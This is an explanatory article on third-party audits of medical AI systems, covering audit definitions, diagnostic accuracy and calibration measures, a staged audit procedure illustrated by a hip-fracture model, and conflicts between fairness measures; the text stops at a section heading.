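# Third-party audits of medical AI systems: what they can check, what access they need and how testing is staged before clinical use

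## What a third-party audit of medical AI is

A third-party audit of a medical AI system is an examination, against stated questions or criteria, by people independent of both its developer and the hospital that deploys it. The auditors usually want to know how often the system gives wrong or harmful outputs, what happens when it does, and whether some groups of patients get worse results than others. To find out, they may run it on stored patient records, feed it difficult cases, read the developer's documentation or watch clinicians use it. Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Health*, argued that an audit team needs technical, clinical and regulatory expertise, because a tool that performs well on a test set may not help in the clinic.

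An audit starts from the system's intended use, a statement of what the system does, which patients it is for, who should use it and in what setting. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) point out in *The medical algorithmic audit* that the developer writes this statement, but the hospital has to judge whether it matches the task at hand.

### Four kinds of clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning (methods that derive rules from past data) to inform or make decisions about patients. Auditors encounter four kinds of clinical AI.

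Image readers are AI systems that check scans, slides and photographs for signs of disease. For example, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara scores mammograms for the risk of breast cancer. In MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's screening program, one radiologist read each exam with a low or intermediate score and two read each exam with a high score, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

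Risk-score software runs inside the electronic patient record and calculates a number from its contents. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the record-software company Epic Systems, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic released version 2 in 2022 and counted 731 hospitals using it in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied it at four US health systems, where the software recalculated each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes.

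Language models produce free text, such as a list of possible diagnoses for a doctor or an answer to a worried patient. Researchers tested one recent example, a generative-AI decision support system for primary care, in a cluster-randomized trial. This design randomly assigns the tool to groups, such as clinics, rather than to individual patients. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) cites that trial and another in which clinicians and an AI system worked on diagnoses together.

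Agents take several steps without waiting for a person in between. In 2025, Dyke Ferber and colleagues described an agent for cancer care in the journal *Nature Cancer*. It is a language model that calls image-analysis tools, looks up guidelines and research, and then drafts a recommendation.

Errors are easier to define for some of these systems than for others. A biopsy can show whether an AI mammogram reader was right. It is less clear what counts as an error when a language model names the right disease but leaves out the advice to go to hospital that night, or when an agent reaches a sensible-looking plan from a scan that one of its tools misread.

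### First, second and third parties

The term "third-party audit" comes from the auditing of organizations. In *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. An organization conducts a first-party audit on itself or has someone conduct it on its behalf. Those with an interest in the organization, such as its customers, conduct second-party audits. Independent bodies conduct third-party audits, and ISO includes certifiers and government regulators among them. For clinical AI, an audit by the developer's own safety team is first-party, and a hospital's audit of a product it may buy is second-party.

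Definitions differ on whether an auditor paid by the developer counts as a third party. Under the definitions in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a consultancy that a developer pays to examine its product performs a second-party audit, because a third party has no contract with the developer. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, require only that the assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so the same consultancy could count as a third party. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, conclude from such ambiguities that the institutional details matter more than the name. They give the example of HireVue, a maker of hiring software, which hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it and then controlled the release of the results.

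People also disagree about whether uninvited scrutiny counts as auditing. Academics and journalists have exposed many faulty algorithms, but Raji and colleagues note that this work is not conventionally called auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) similarly requires an external audit to have formal access to the system and end in a stated outcome, such as pass or fail.

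The sepsis study by Wong and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into these categories. It was independent of Epic and measured what an auditor would want to measure. But most of its authors work at health systems that run the model, so the study is closer to a customer's check than to a third-party audit in the strict sense.

Some researchers prefer the term "assurance" to "audit". Kim and colleagues use "audit" for a search for faults in a system's results, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for broader work that also examines how an organization built the system and helps improve the system along the way. Medical usage is looser. For example, the audit that Liu and colleagues describe includes plans for reducing the risks it uncovers.

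### Audits and other kinds of check

Benchmark scores, regulators' decisions, accreditations and clinical trials are evidence of different things. None of them shows that a system is safe at a given hospital, although people often cite them as if they did.

| Check | Question it answers | What it could look like for a mammogram reader |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Does this system work safely, and equally well across patient groups, under the conditions of its use? | Outside testers measure missed cancers by age, ethnicity and scanner type |
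| Benchmark | How does the system score on a fixed set of cases, compared with other systems? | Several products read the same archive of mammograms with known diagnoses |
| Regulator's review | May the developer sell the system for its stated intended use? | Officials examine the developer's file before the product reaches the market |
| Accreditation | Does an organization meet a standard for how it works? | Assessors inspect how a clinic chooses and monitors its software |
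| Clinical trial | Do results improve when clinicians use the system? | Chance assigns women to AI-supported or standard reading |

The categories overlap. ISO counts regulatory audits as third-party audits, and Raji and colleagues use review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example of one. They also criticize the FDA for largely deferring to companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data. A formally independent review can therefore rely on the developer's evidence. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes the European Union's legal requirement that AI systems that count as high-risk medical devices undergo a conformity assessment by a "notified body". This is an organization that a member state designates to check products.

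A trial can measure how well radiologists and software work together, which testing the software alone cannot. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. These results come from one Swedish program, so an auditor at a hospital with different scanners, patients and staffing would still have to check whether they apply there.

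### The basic measures

Most systems that read images or score risk produce a number, and someone has to choose the threshold, called the operating point, above which the system flags a patient. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

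Neither figure tells a clinician how likely it is that a flagged patient is ill. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it depends heavily on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the patients tested. Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of patients have the condition. For every 10,000 patients:

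| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,160 flagged patients, 180 have the condition, or about 15.5%. The other 980 are false alarms: the system errs on only a tenth of the healthy patients, but there are 49 healthy patients for every ill one. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

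If the same software is used in a clinic where 20% of patients have the condition, its positive predictive value rises to about 69%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC) measures how well a system ranks patients, whatever the threshold. It equals the probability that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than a patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. They pooled three outside studies of the first Epic Sepsis Model and found an AUC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic said in a statement to TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the review mostly covered first-generation models. Version 2 did better,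 with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four sites Wong and colleagues studied.

A model with a high AUC can still have a low positive predictive value. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the AUC was highest (0.92), 20% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was 0.85. MetroHealth's percentage was lower because sepsis was less common there, at 1.8% of the encounters analyzed compared with 6.4% in Oregon. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Emory's threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, so an audit result that omits the threshold is hard to use at other sites.

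Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the event. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a software update halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, but a doctor who treats patients at a predicted risk of 20% or more would start to miss some who need treatment. Calibration can also worsen without an update. *Toward universal representations of the living* cites work by Davis and colleagues on models of acute kidney injury, which kept ranking patients well for years while their calibration steadily worsened.

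### Safety and bias

In an audit, safety covers wrong or harmful outputs and their consequences. Liu and colleagues distinguish a single error from a failure mode, a condition under which the system errs repeatedly. They also count some correct outputs as errors. For example, a skin cancer classifier that responds to the marks a surgeon drew around a mole may classify that mole correctly, but it is likely to fail on a patient without the marks.

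Bias is a difference between groups in how well the system performs or in how much patients gain from it. A system can pass on safety and fail here. Suppose that in the example above, 20 of the 200 patients with the condition belong to a minority group, and that the system finds 170 of the other 180 but only 10 of these 20. Overall sensitivity is still 90%. For the minority it is 50%, and an auditor who checked only the total against a 90% standard would see nothing wrong. (For those patients, of course, the bias is a safety problem.)

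The opposite case is a system that serves everyone equally badly. The sepsis model partly fits this description. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from the groups' differing rates of sepsis. Yet staff would have to handle or silence roughly 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis caught within the next 12 hours. Patel and colleagues note that false alarms can lead to needless tests and antibiotics, and can cause clinicians to stop paying attention. The sepsis study was not designed to measure effects on patients' outcomes, so the alert burden is a reason for concern but does not prove that patients were harmed.

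Even the reassuring part of that result is limited, because performance in each group was reported as AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* warns that a model may rank patients equally well in every group while consistently overestimating or underestimating risk in one of them. An audit for bias therefore also has to check calibration in each group.

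### Where the practice came from

Hospitals examined their own results long before they used software. In the 1910s, the Boston surgeon Ernest Codman followed up his patients to learn what each operation had achieved, and published his errors. The British government's 1989 white paper *Working for Patients* called for hospital doctors to take part in regular medical audit, in which they compare care with a standard, correct what falls short and measure again.

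Engineers contributed failure modes and effects analysis, a method for anticipating problems. A team lists the ways each part of a system could fail, traces the consequences and ranks the risks. Liu and colleagues apply this method to medical algorithms but caution that it guides the auditor's thinking and cannot establish that a system is acceptable. Medical device makers already use ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management, which Oala and colleagues list among the standards relevant to health AI.

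Auditors of medical AI look for differences between groups in large part because of algorithm auditing outside medicine. *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software, was a landmark. According to Raji and colleagues, the US government's regular tests of face recognition had not measured demographic differences before that study. When the testers did measure them, they found that some software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Also in 2018, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization set up a joint group on AI for health, which later drafted audit methods and tested them on real tools.

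Liu and colleagues adapted their step-by-step procedure for medicine from a method designed for companies to audit themselves. They expected developers and hospital staff to share the work. An outside auditor who follows the same steps needs the developer to supply much of what an insider would already know.

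## How an audit is carried out, step by step

Liu and colleagues divide a medical algorithmic audit into five stages, followed by a plan for the next audit. They wrote the procedure for developers, who can change a system that fails, and for hospitals, which usually can't change the system but can change how their staff use it.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The developer's statement of intended use and the hospital's goals | Statements of intended use and intended impact |
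| Mapping | Knowledge of the software, the clinical pathway and past failures | A ranked list of risks, and a list of the people and data the audit needs |
| Artifact collection | Requests to the developer and the hospital | Documents, datasets and a way to run the model |
| Testing | Cases with known diagnoses, and the ranked risks | Patterns of error, and performance by subgroup |
| Reflection | Test results, compared with the intended use and impact | A decision, a plan to reduce risks, a summary report and a plan for re-audit |

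Their worked example comes from a companion study, *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), which tested a neural network that detects hip fractures on pelvic x-rays. Most of the study team had also built the model, using 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, helped build it, carried out the audit and co-wrote the audit procedure. This was therefore a first-party audit, with better access than most outsiders would get.

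The model did very well at first, in a reader study where it and five radiologists read 400 x-rays from emergency patients, 200 with a fracture and 200 without. The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. At its preset threshold of 0.62, the model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, giving a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, both higher than any of the radiologists achieved.

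The size of the model's lead depends partly on the scoring. Readers could answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging", which the researchers did not count as a detection in the main analysis. When they did, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

### Scoping

Scoping produces two short statements, one on the model's intended use and one on its intended impact. The hip model's intended use is to detect fractures on x-rays, after which an orthopedic team admits the patient and orders more imaging if necessary. Its intended impact is the improvement that should follow, which here means quicker admission and surgery, fewer unnecessary scans and better recovery. Liu and colleagues think hospitals are better placed than developers to define the impact. Two hospitals may buy the same software for different reasons, and they would then count different things as failure. Auditors should also write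 down any outcome so severe that it must never happen, as surgeons do with operations on the wrong limb.

This stage goes wrong when the intended use is vague or leaves out many of the hospital's patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues excluded hips with metal implants, which made up 18,981 of 69,344 hip images (27%), because fractures in those hips look different and raise different clinical questions. The share among emergency patients may be lower, since the archive also held x-rays from the rest of the hospital. The software can recognize these images and set them aside, but a hospital that expected help with every hip x-ray would not get it.

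### Mapping and the risk priority number

In the mapping stage, auditors work out which people and resources they need, and then carry out a failure modes and effects analysis of both the software and the patient's path through the hospital. The developer knows most about the software, while clinicians know which patients get an x-ray, who sees the result and whether anyone would catch a mistake before it did harm.

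The list of possible failures can get long, so auditors rank it with a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Severity is how bad the consequences would be, occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection is how hard it would be to notice in time. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a 2026 hospital study of how tissue samples travel from surgeon to pathologist, scores each from 1 to 10. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* uses similar scores for a clinical AI system, including these:

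| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault corrupts the output | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Unsuitable input leads to a wrong prediction | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Clinician misreads the data through human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Clinician misreads the data because the AI output is wrong | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| Unstable model makes a wrong prediction | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

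The unstable model ranks first mainly because of its detection score, as staff would have almost no chance of noticing a mistake.

Liu and colleagues insist that the RPN ranks risks and does not measure safety, and they advise against setting a cut-off for acceptable risk. The scores are judgments on an arbitrary scale, so a failure with an RPN of 240 is not twice as dangerous as one with 120. The two failures that score 120 also differ, since one is twice as common but easier to catch. Totals also depend on the scale used. The hip auditors scored severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (injury, death or extreme loss of trust) and occurrence from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). They left out detection because staff could not easily have detected most of the risks, so nearly all would have received the same detection score. Their highest possible total was therefore 16,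 compared with 1,000 on the hospital scale.

Auditors can use the ranking to decide where to look first. Its main limitation is that a team can only rank the failures it thinks of, and another team might think of different ones or score them differently. In the hip audit, the most worrying weakness was not among the subgroups the auditors had defined in advance.

Some teams now use language models to lengthen their lists of possible failures. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, medical physicists, software developers and other staff each asked a language model of their choice for ways a radiotherapy tool could fail. They chose not to standardize the prompts so that they would get as many ideas as possible. This may make a team's list more complete, but it doesn't make lists more consistent between teams.

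### Collecting documents and data

Auditors next gather the evidence, which Liu and colleagues call artifacts. They ask for a summary of the model and its version, the results of earlier tests, and a diagram of how data travel from the scanner to the model, including any images the software discards. They also need test cases and a way to run the model on them, even if they never see its code.

Training data are a low priority for auditors because deep learning models can make almost no errors on their training cases and still do badly on new ones. Developers also rarely want to hand over such valuable data. A datasheet is easier to get, and it describes where the data came from, what they contain and how people labeled them. It can also point to likely weaknesses, such as a group with very few patients.

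This stage can fail because the developer refuses to share information or because nobody has it. Hospitals don't routinely establish the true diagnosis for every patient on whom they use AI, so auditors of a system in live use may have to rely on incident reports and staff feedback, which leave out errors that nobody noticed. To establish the true diagnoses in the hip study, the researchers had to combine x-ray reports, later CT and MRI scans and surgical records, and follow patients for at least six months.

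The auditors had the hip model, its design documents, and the test images with heat maps of the regions that most influenced each output. They did not have data on race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the model worked equally well across those groups.

### Exploratory error analysis

Liu and colleagues consider testing the hardest stage to standardize because each system carries different risks. One of the three kinds of test they describe is exploratory error analysis, in which an expert looks at every error, compares the errors with cases the model got right, and tries to see what the errors have in common.

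A radiologist examined all ten errors the hip model made in the reader study. Hips with abnormal bones or joints appeared among them more often than expected. The team then reviewed all 400 x-rays and found six such cases, with either severe deformity of the head of the thigh bone or Paget's disease, a disorder that disrupts normal bone renewal. The model was wrong on 50% of these six, compared with 2.5% of all 400.

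Three errors in six cases is very little evidence. An exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 12% to 88%. The auditors also chose to examine this group because they had seen errors in it, which tends to exaggerate the rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable, and say the purpose is to discover possible problems. That seems right to me, and it means the 50% figure is a reason to collect more x-rays of abnormal hips, but hospitals should not use it as an estimate for planning.

 

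The model also missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would have spotted easily. The heat maps suggested that the model relied heavily on the inner edge of the bone, which forms part of a smooth curve in a healthy hip. The broken pieces in this x-ray happened to form a similar curve, which may explain the miss. The researchers call this explanation speculative because it rests on one case. Heat maps are also weak evidence. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) cites work showing that even untrained networks can produce heat maps that look reassuring.

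### Subgroup testing and learned shortcuts

In subgroup testing, auditors measure performance separately for different kinds of patient or image. The easiest groups to test are those defined by details already in the records, such as age, sex and hospital. The hip model's AUC was slightly lower in patients over 80 (0.988), but so was the radiologists'.

Other groups matter clinically but have no label, so someone has to label the images by hand. For the hip audit, a radiologist sorted the fractures by location and by how far the bone had moved. The model did at least as well as the radiologists in every group except subtle fractures, where its AUC was 0.964 and theirs was 0.982. There were only nine subtle fractures, so the difference may be due to chance. But doctors tend to miss these fractures on a first x-ray, so they are where a hospital would most want help.

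A serious failure can go unnoticed when it affects a subgroup that isn't labeled in the data. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest x-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, but many of the x-rays showed patients who had already been treated with a chest drain. The AUC was 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on those without. The model had learned to recognize the drain and had not adequately learned the signs of the disease, so it did worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

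The drain is a learned shortcut, a feature that occurs with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Shortcuts can be invisible to a person looking at the image. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a different hip fracture model, which was trained on 17,587 x-rays and reached an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, other models could identify the scanner almost perfectly and could often predict whether a doctor had marked the x-ray as a priority. Such details can strongly predict who has a fracture, and hospital variables alone did so with an AUC of 0.89.

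The researchers tested how much the fracture model depended on this information by building test sets in which patients with and without fractures were alike in other ways. The AUC dropped to 0.67 when they matched patients on traits such as age, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, about the same as guessing, when they also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner. They ran a similar check on the Adelaide model, matching on fewer variables, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. An auditor can repeat this check only if the hospital supplies those variables along with the images.

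An auditor who tests many small subgroups will find some in which the system appears to perform poorly just by chance, so Liu and colleagues recommend confirming any finding in a larger sample.

### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, auditors try to make the system fail. They may alter an input and see whether the output changes, simulate difficult cases, or collect real cases they expect to cause trouble. Liu and colleagues cite DeGrave and colleagues, who showed that the position of the patient's shoulders, and the markers that technicians place to show left and right, could mislead a model that detected COVID-19 on chest x-rays.

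Adversarial tests can show that a weakness exists, but not how often it will affect patients. They may require access to the model itself. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report error analysis and subgroup tests for the hip model, but no adversarial tests.

### The same model at another hospital

The researchers in the hip study also validated the model externally by running it unchanged on x-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California. After exclusions, they had 40 images with fractures and 41 without. The AUC was 0.980, close to the Adelaide result. But at the preset threshold of 0.62, the model missed ten of the 40 fractures, so sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, while specificity was 100%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that the drop in sensitivity would make the model clinically unusable there.

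The sample was small, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop in sensitivity. An exact 95% confidence interval for the Stanford sensitivity runs from about 59% to 87%, well below the Adelaide figure. The drop didn't show in the AUC because the model still ranked most fractures above most healthy hips at Stanford, even though it scored many fractures below 0.62. Oakden-Rayner wrote that the team had no reasonable explanation for the low scores.

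When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.0001, sensitivity rose to 97.4% and specificity fell to 87.8%. They chose this threshold after seeing the Stanford results, so a hospital would have to check it on new cases before relying on it.

### What an audit can end in

In the reflection stage, auditors compare the results with the intended use and impact, and recommend what to do. Liu and colleagues describe several options, which auditors can combine:

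- **Retraining.** The developer can add more examples of the cases that the model gets wrong, or give existing examples more weight. For the hip model this would mean finding many more x-rays of abnormal bones, when a set of 400 contained six. Retraining also produces a different model, which needs testing again and may need a new review by the regulator.
- **A new threshold.** This is quicker, because the model stays the same. At Stanford, the lower threshold would have caught nearly all the fractures at the cost of false alarms in five of the 41 healthy hips.
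- **Human checking.** The hospital can require a person to verify the output, either for everyone or for groups in which the model does badly. This works best for errors that are easy to spot. The hip auditors thought that staff would have trouble detecting most of the risks they had listed.
- **Narrower use.** The hospital or developer can exclude the patients on whom the model fails. Staff have to be able to recognize those patients before the model reads the x-ray, which is not always possible.
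- **Withdrawal.** The hospital can stop using the system, though a sudden stop can also harm patients if staff have come to depend on it. Some hospitals may prefer to agree in advance on a minimum level of performance below which they will switch it off.

The auditors of the hip model wanted to monitor its false alarms in patients with deformed thigh bones, and to exclude those patients if further evidence confirmed the problem. They did not recommend abandoning the model, and the team planned a randomized trial as the next step.

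Liu and colleagues raise the objection that excluding patients could legitimize a two-tier system in which some groups get worse care. The strength of this objection depends on what the excluded patients get instead. A patient with Paget's disease would have a doctor read the x-ray, as happens now, which may well be better than a model that often gets such cases wrong. The patient would lose out if the hospital then cut the number of radiologists, or if everyone else got much faster treatment. The objection is stronger when the excluded group already gets worse care, for instance an ethnic minority with few patients in the training data. Exclusion would protect these patients from the model's errors, but it would also give the developer less reason to fix those errors.

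### The report, the next audit and the choice of auditor

The auditors record the evidence, ranked risks, test results and decisions in a summary report, and share it with the developer and the staff who use the system. Liu and colleagues also want auditors to report errors to regulators, including those that staff caught in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguards.

The re-audit starts from the report, which shows the next auditors which risks ranked highest. They can check whether the fixes worked and ask what the developer has changed since. They should keep the same scoring scales so they can compare the rankings. But a different team may score the same risk differently, so a change in rank does not prove that the risk has changed.

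The 2022 procedure does not specify who should carry out the audit. The work requires clinical, statistical and computing skills that medical schools do not teach together, and few clinicians have the right training. According to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists had recommended that imaging departments appoint a radiologist to carry out regular audits, and was building audit into its practice standards.

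Liu and colleagues favor joint audits, which would let developers and hospitals learn from each other and would solve many access problems. But joint audits would also give the developer a say in which risks to test and how to describe the results, which a third-party audit is supposed to prevent.

### Newer frameworks

The prototype Kim and colleagues published in January 2026 is for outside assessors and covers AI in any field. The assessors first identify the people responsible for the system, along with its users and those it affects. They interview these people about each stage of the system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after launch, and collect data, code and documents. They then grade both the process and the results at each stage on a four-level scale, from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

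Finally, the assessors give the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means that they did not get enough access to evaluate it. This is useful because a developer that withholds information gets a poor grade instead of no grade.

The researchers tried the prototype on two non-medical systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also showed the framework to six experts in AI auditing and governance.

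The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the software would probably have missed. The firm had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI. The developers had not properly consulted the intended users, who disliked the tool, and the firm never deployed it. Both organizations had lost some knowledge of earlier decisions when staff left. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessment may be most valuable early, before an organization has spent much on a system.

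The experts thought the framework was comprehensive and easy to learn, but some doubted that companies would volunteer for it. One could not "fathom" any organization they had worked with doing so. Some interviewees without technical backgrounds struggled with the questions, and one expert found the framework too general.

These early results cover only part of the method. The researchers did not collect either system's data, performance figures or documentation, so they did not test how well assessors could grade results. The prototype and the 2022 procedure complement each other because they can reveal different things. A radiologist found the hip model's difficulty with abnormal bones by looking at its errors, and interviews would probably not have revealed it. The auditors could not have learned from those errors whether emergency doctors wanted the software.

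Other recent proposals change when an audit happens or what it examines. *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Palama, Kadiri and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes continuous monitoring, with rules set in advance for who must act when a problem appears. The framework is based on existing literature, and the paper reports no trial of it.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to review AI failures after they happen. It adapts the meetings in which doctors review deaths and complications without assigning blame. Reviewers classify what triggered the failure, how it arose, how it affected care and what should change. Two clinicians independently classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but five cases are too few to show how the method would work in a busy hospital.

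*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) applies auditing to systems that make a series of decisions about a patient. Its auditors judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, and rate its potential for harm separately from its clinical validity. An audit of the final diagnosis alone could pass a system that got the diagnosis right but ordered a dangerous and unnecessary test along the way. The auditors then go back to the first failure that someone could have acted on, give the system corrective feedback, and check whether its later decisions improve without creating new risks.

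## Testing for unequal performance between patient groups

The hip fracture auditors compared AUC between groups, but groups with equal AUCs can still have different rates of missed diagnoses and false alarms. To test for bias, an auditor has to decide which measure should be equal across groups, because a system can rarely make them all equal at once.

### Four measures

Auditors commonly use four measures. For a system that sorts patients in groups A and B into flagged and unflagged, or gives them a risk score r:

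| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity | P(flagged, given ill) is the same in A and B |
| Equal false-positive rate | P(flagged, given healthy) is the same in A and B |
| Equal positive predictive value | P(ill, given flagged) is the same in A and B |
| Calibration within groups | P(ill, given score r) = r in A and in B, for every r |

P stands for probability, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is 1 minus the specificity. Sensitivity and the FPR measure how often the system flags people who are ill and people who are healthy, respectively. A clinician who doesn't yet know whether a patient is ill can use the positive predictive value (PPV) and calibration to interpret the system's output.

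### Why the measures conflict

Suppose that 10% of group A and 20% of group B have a disease, and that a system has a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 50% in both groups. For every 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

A PPV of 50% means one false alarm for every ill patient flagged. Group B has twice as many ill patients, so it gets twice as many false alarms, spread over fewer healthy people. A healthy person in group B is therefore more than twice as likely to get a false alarm, although the system meets two of the four conditions exactly.

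Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation, where p is the prevalence:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalence, their false-positive rates must differ. The developer could raise group B's specificity until its false-positive rate matched group A's 8.9%. But if sensitivity stayed at 80%, group B's PPV would be about 69%, so a flagged patient's chance of having the condition would differ between the groups.

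Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, defended it as calibrated, according to *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), while Chouldechova found large differences in error rates between Black and white defendants. Both findings can be true of the same score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a threshold in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score is calibrated in each group, its average for ill people and its average for healthy people cannot both match across the groups unless the groups have equal disease rates or the score predicts perfectly.

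The conflict also appears in medical models. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of chest x-ray models. They found that the models with the smallest differences in error rates between age groups tended to have the largest differences in calibration (a correlation of −0.85).

### Choosing a measure for a decision

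The auditor should choose the fairness measure before seeing the results, because a developer can usually find some measure on which its product looks fair. The choice depends on what happens to a patient after each kind of error.

When software decides who sees a doctor first, the worst error is to pass an ill patient as healthy, so sensitivity matters most. If a flag leads to a biopsy or a drug with serious side effects, false alarms can harm healthy patients, so the auditor should also compare false-positive rates between groups. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, matters when staff decide how seriously to take an alert. If it is lower for one group, staff may start to ignore that group's alerts.

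Calibration is the natural choice when doctors see a risk score and make their own decisions, because there is then no single threshold at which to count errors, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues. But a poor model can easily be well calibrated. A score that gave every member of a group the group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the ill people in that group.

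The choice of measure can change which group a model appears to serve worse. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that their x-ray models wrongly labelled ill women and ill young people as healthy more often than ill men and ill older people. Yet when the models reported no disease, they were more often right about women and young people, in the latter case because fewer young people were ill to begin with. The researchers gave priority to the rate of missed illness because they had triage in mind, where a missed illness delays treatment.

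An auditor also has to say how large a difference is acceptable, which few researchers do. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 11 compared performance between groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant accuracy gaps of more than five percentage points between groups that differed by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. None of the 78 set a fairness threshold in advance.

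An auditor can check whether a gap could be due to chance with a permutation test, shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often a gap as large as the real one appears. Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) tried this on two models that predicted readmission to hospital, using 1,000 synthetic patients, in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*. One model had a sensitivity gap between men and women of 25.6 percentage points, which shuffling rarely reproduced (p = 0.008). The other model's gap was 5.5 points, and shuffling often produced one as large (p = 0.57).

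The test can rule out chance as the explanation for a gap, but it can't identify the cause. Alu and colleagues built a lower readmission rate for men into the synthetic outcomes and called it bias. A model that predicted those outcomes correctly would flag fewer men, so the same gap could appear if men really were at lower risk. The insignificant result for the second model doesn't show that it has no gap, since 1,000 patients may be too few to confirm a gap of five points.

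### Label bias and the care-management algorithm

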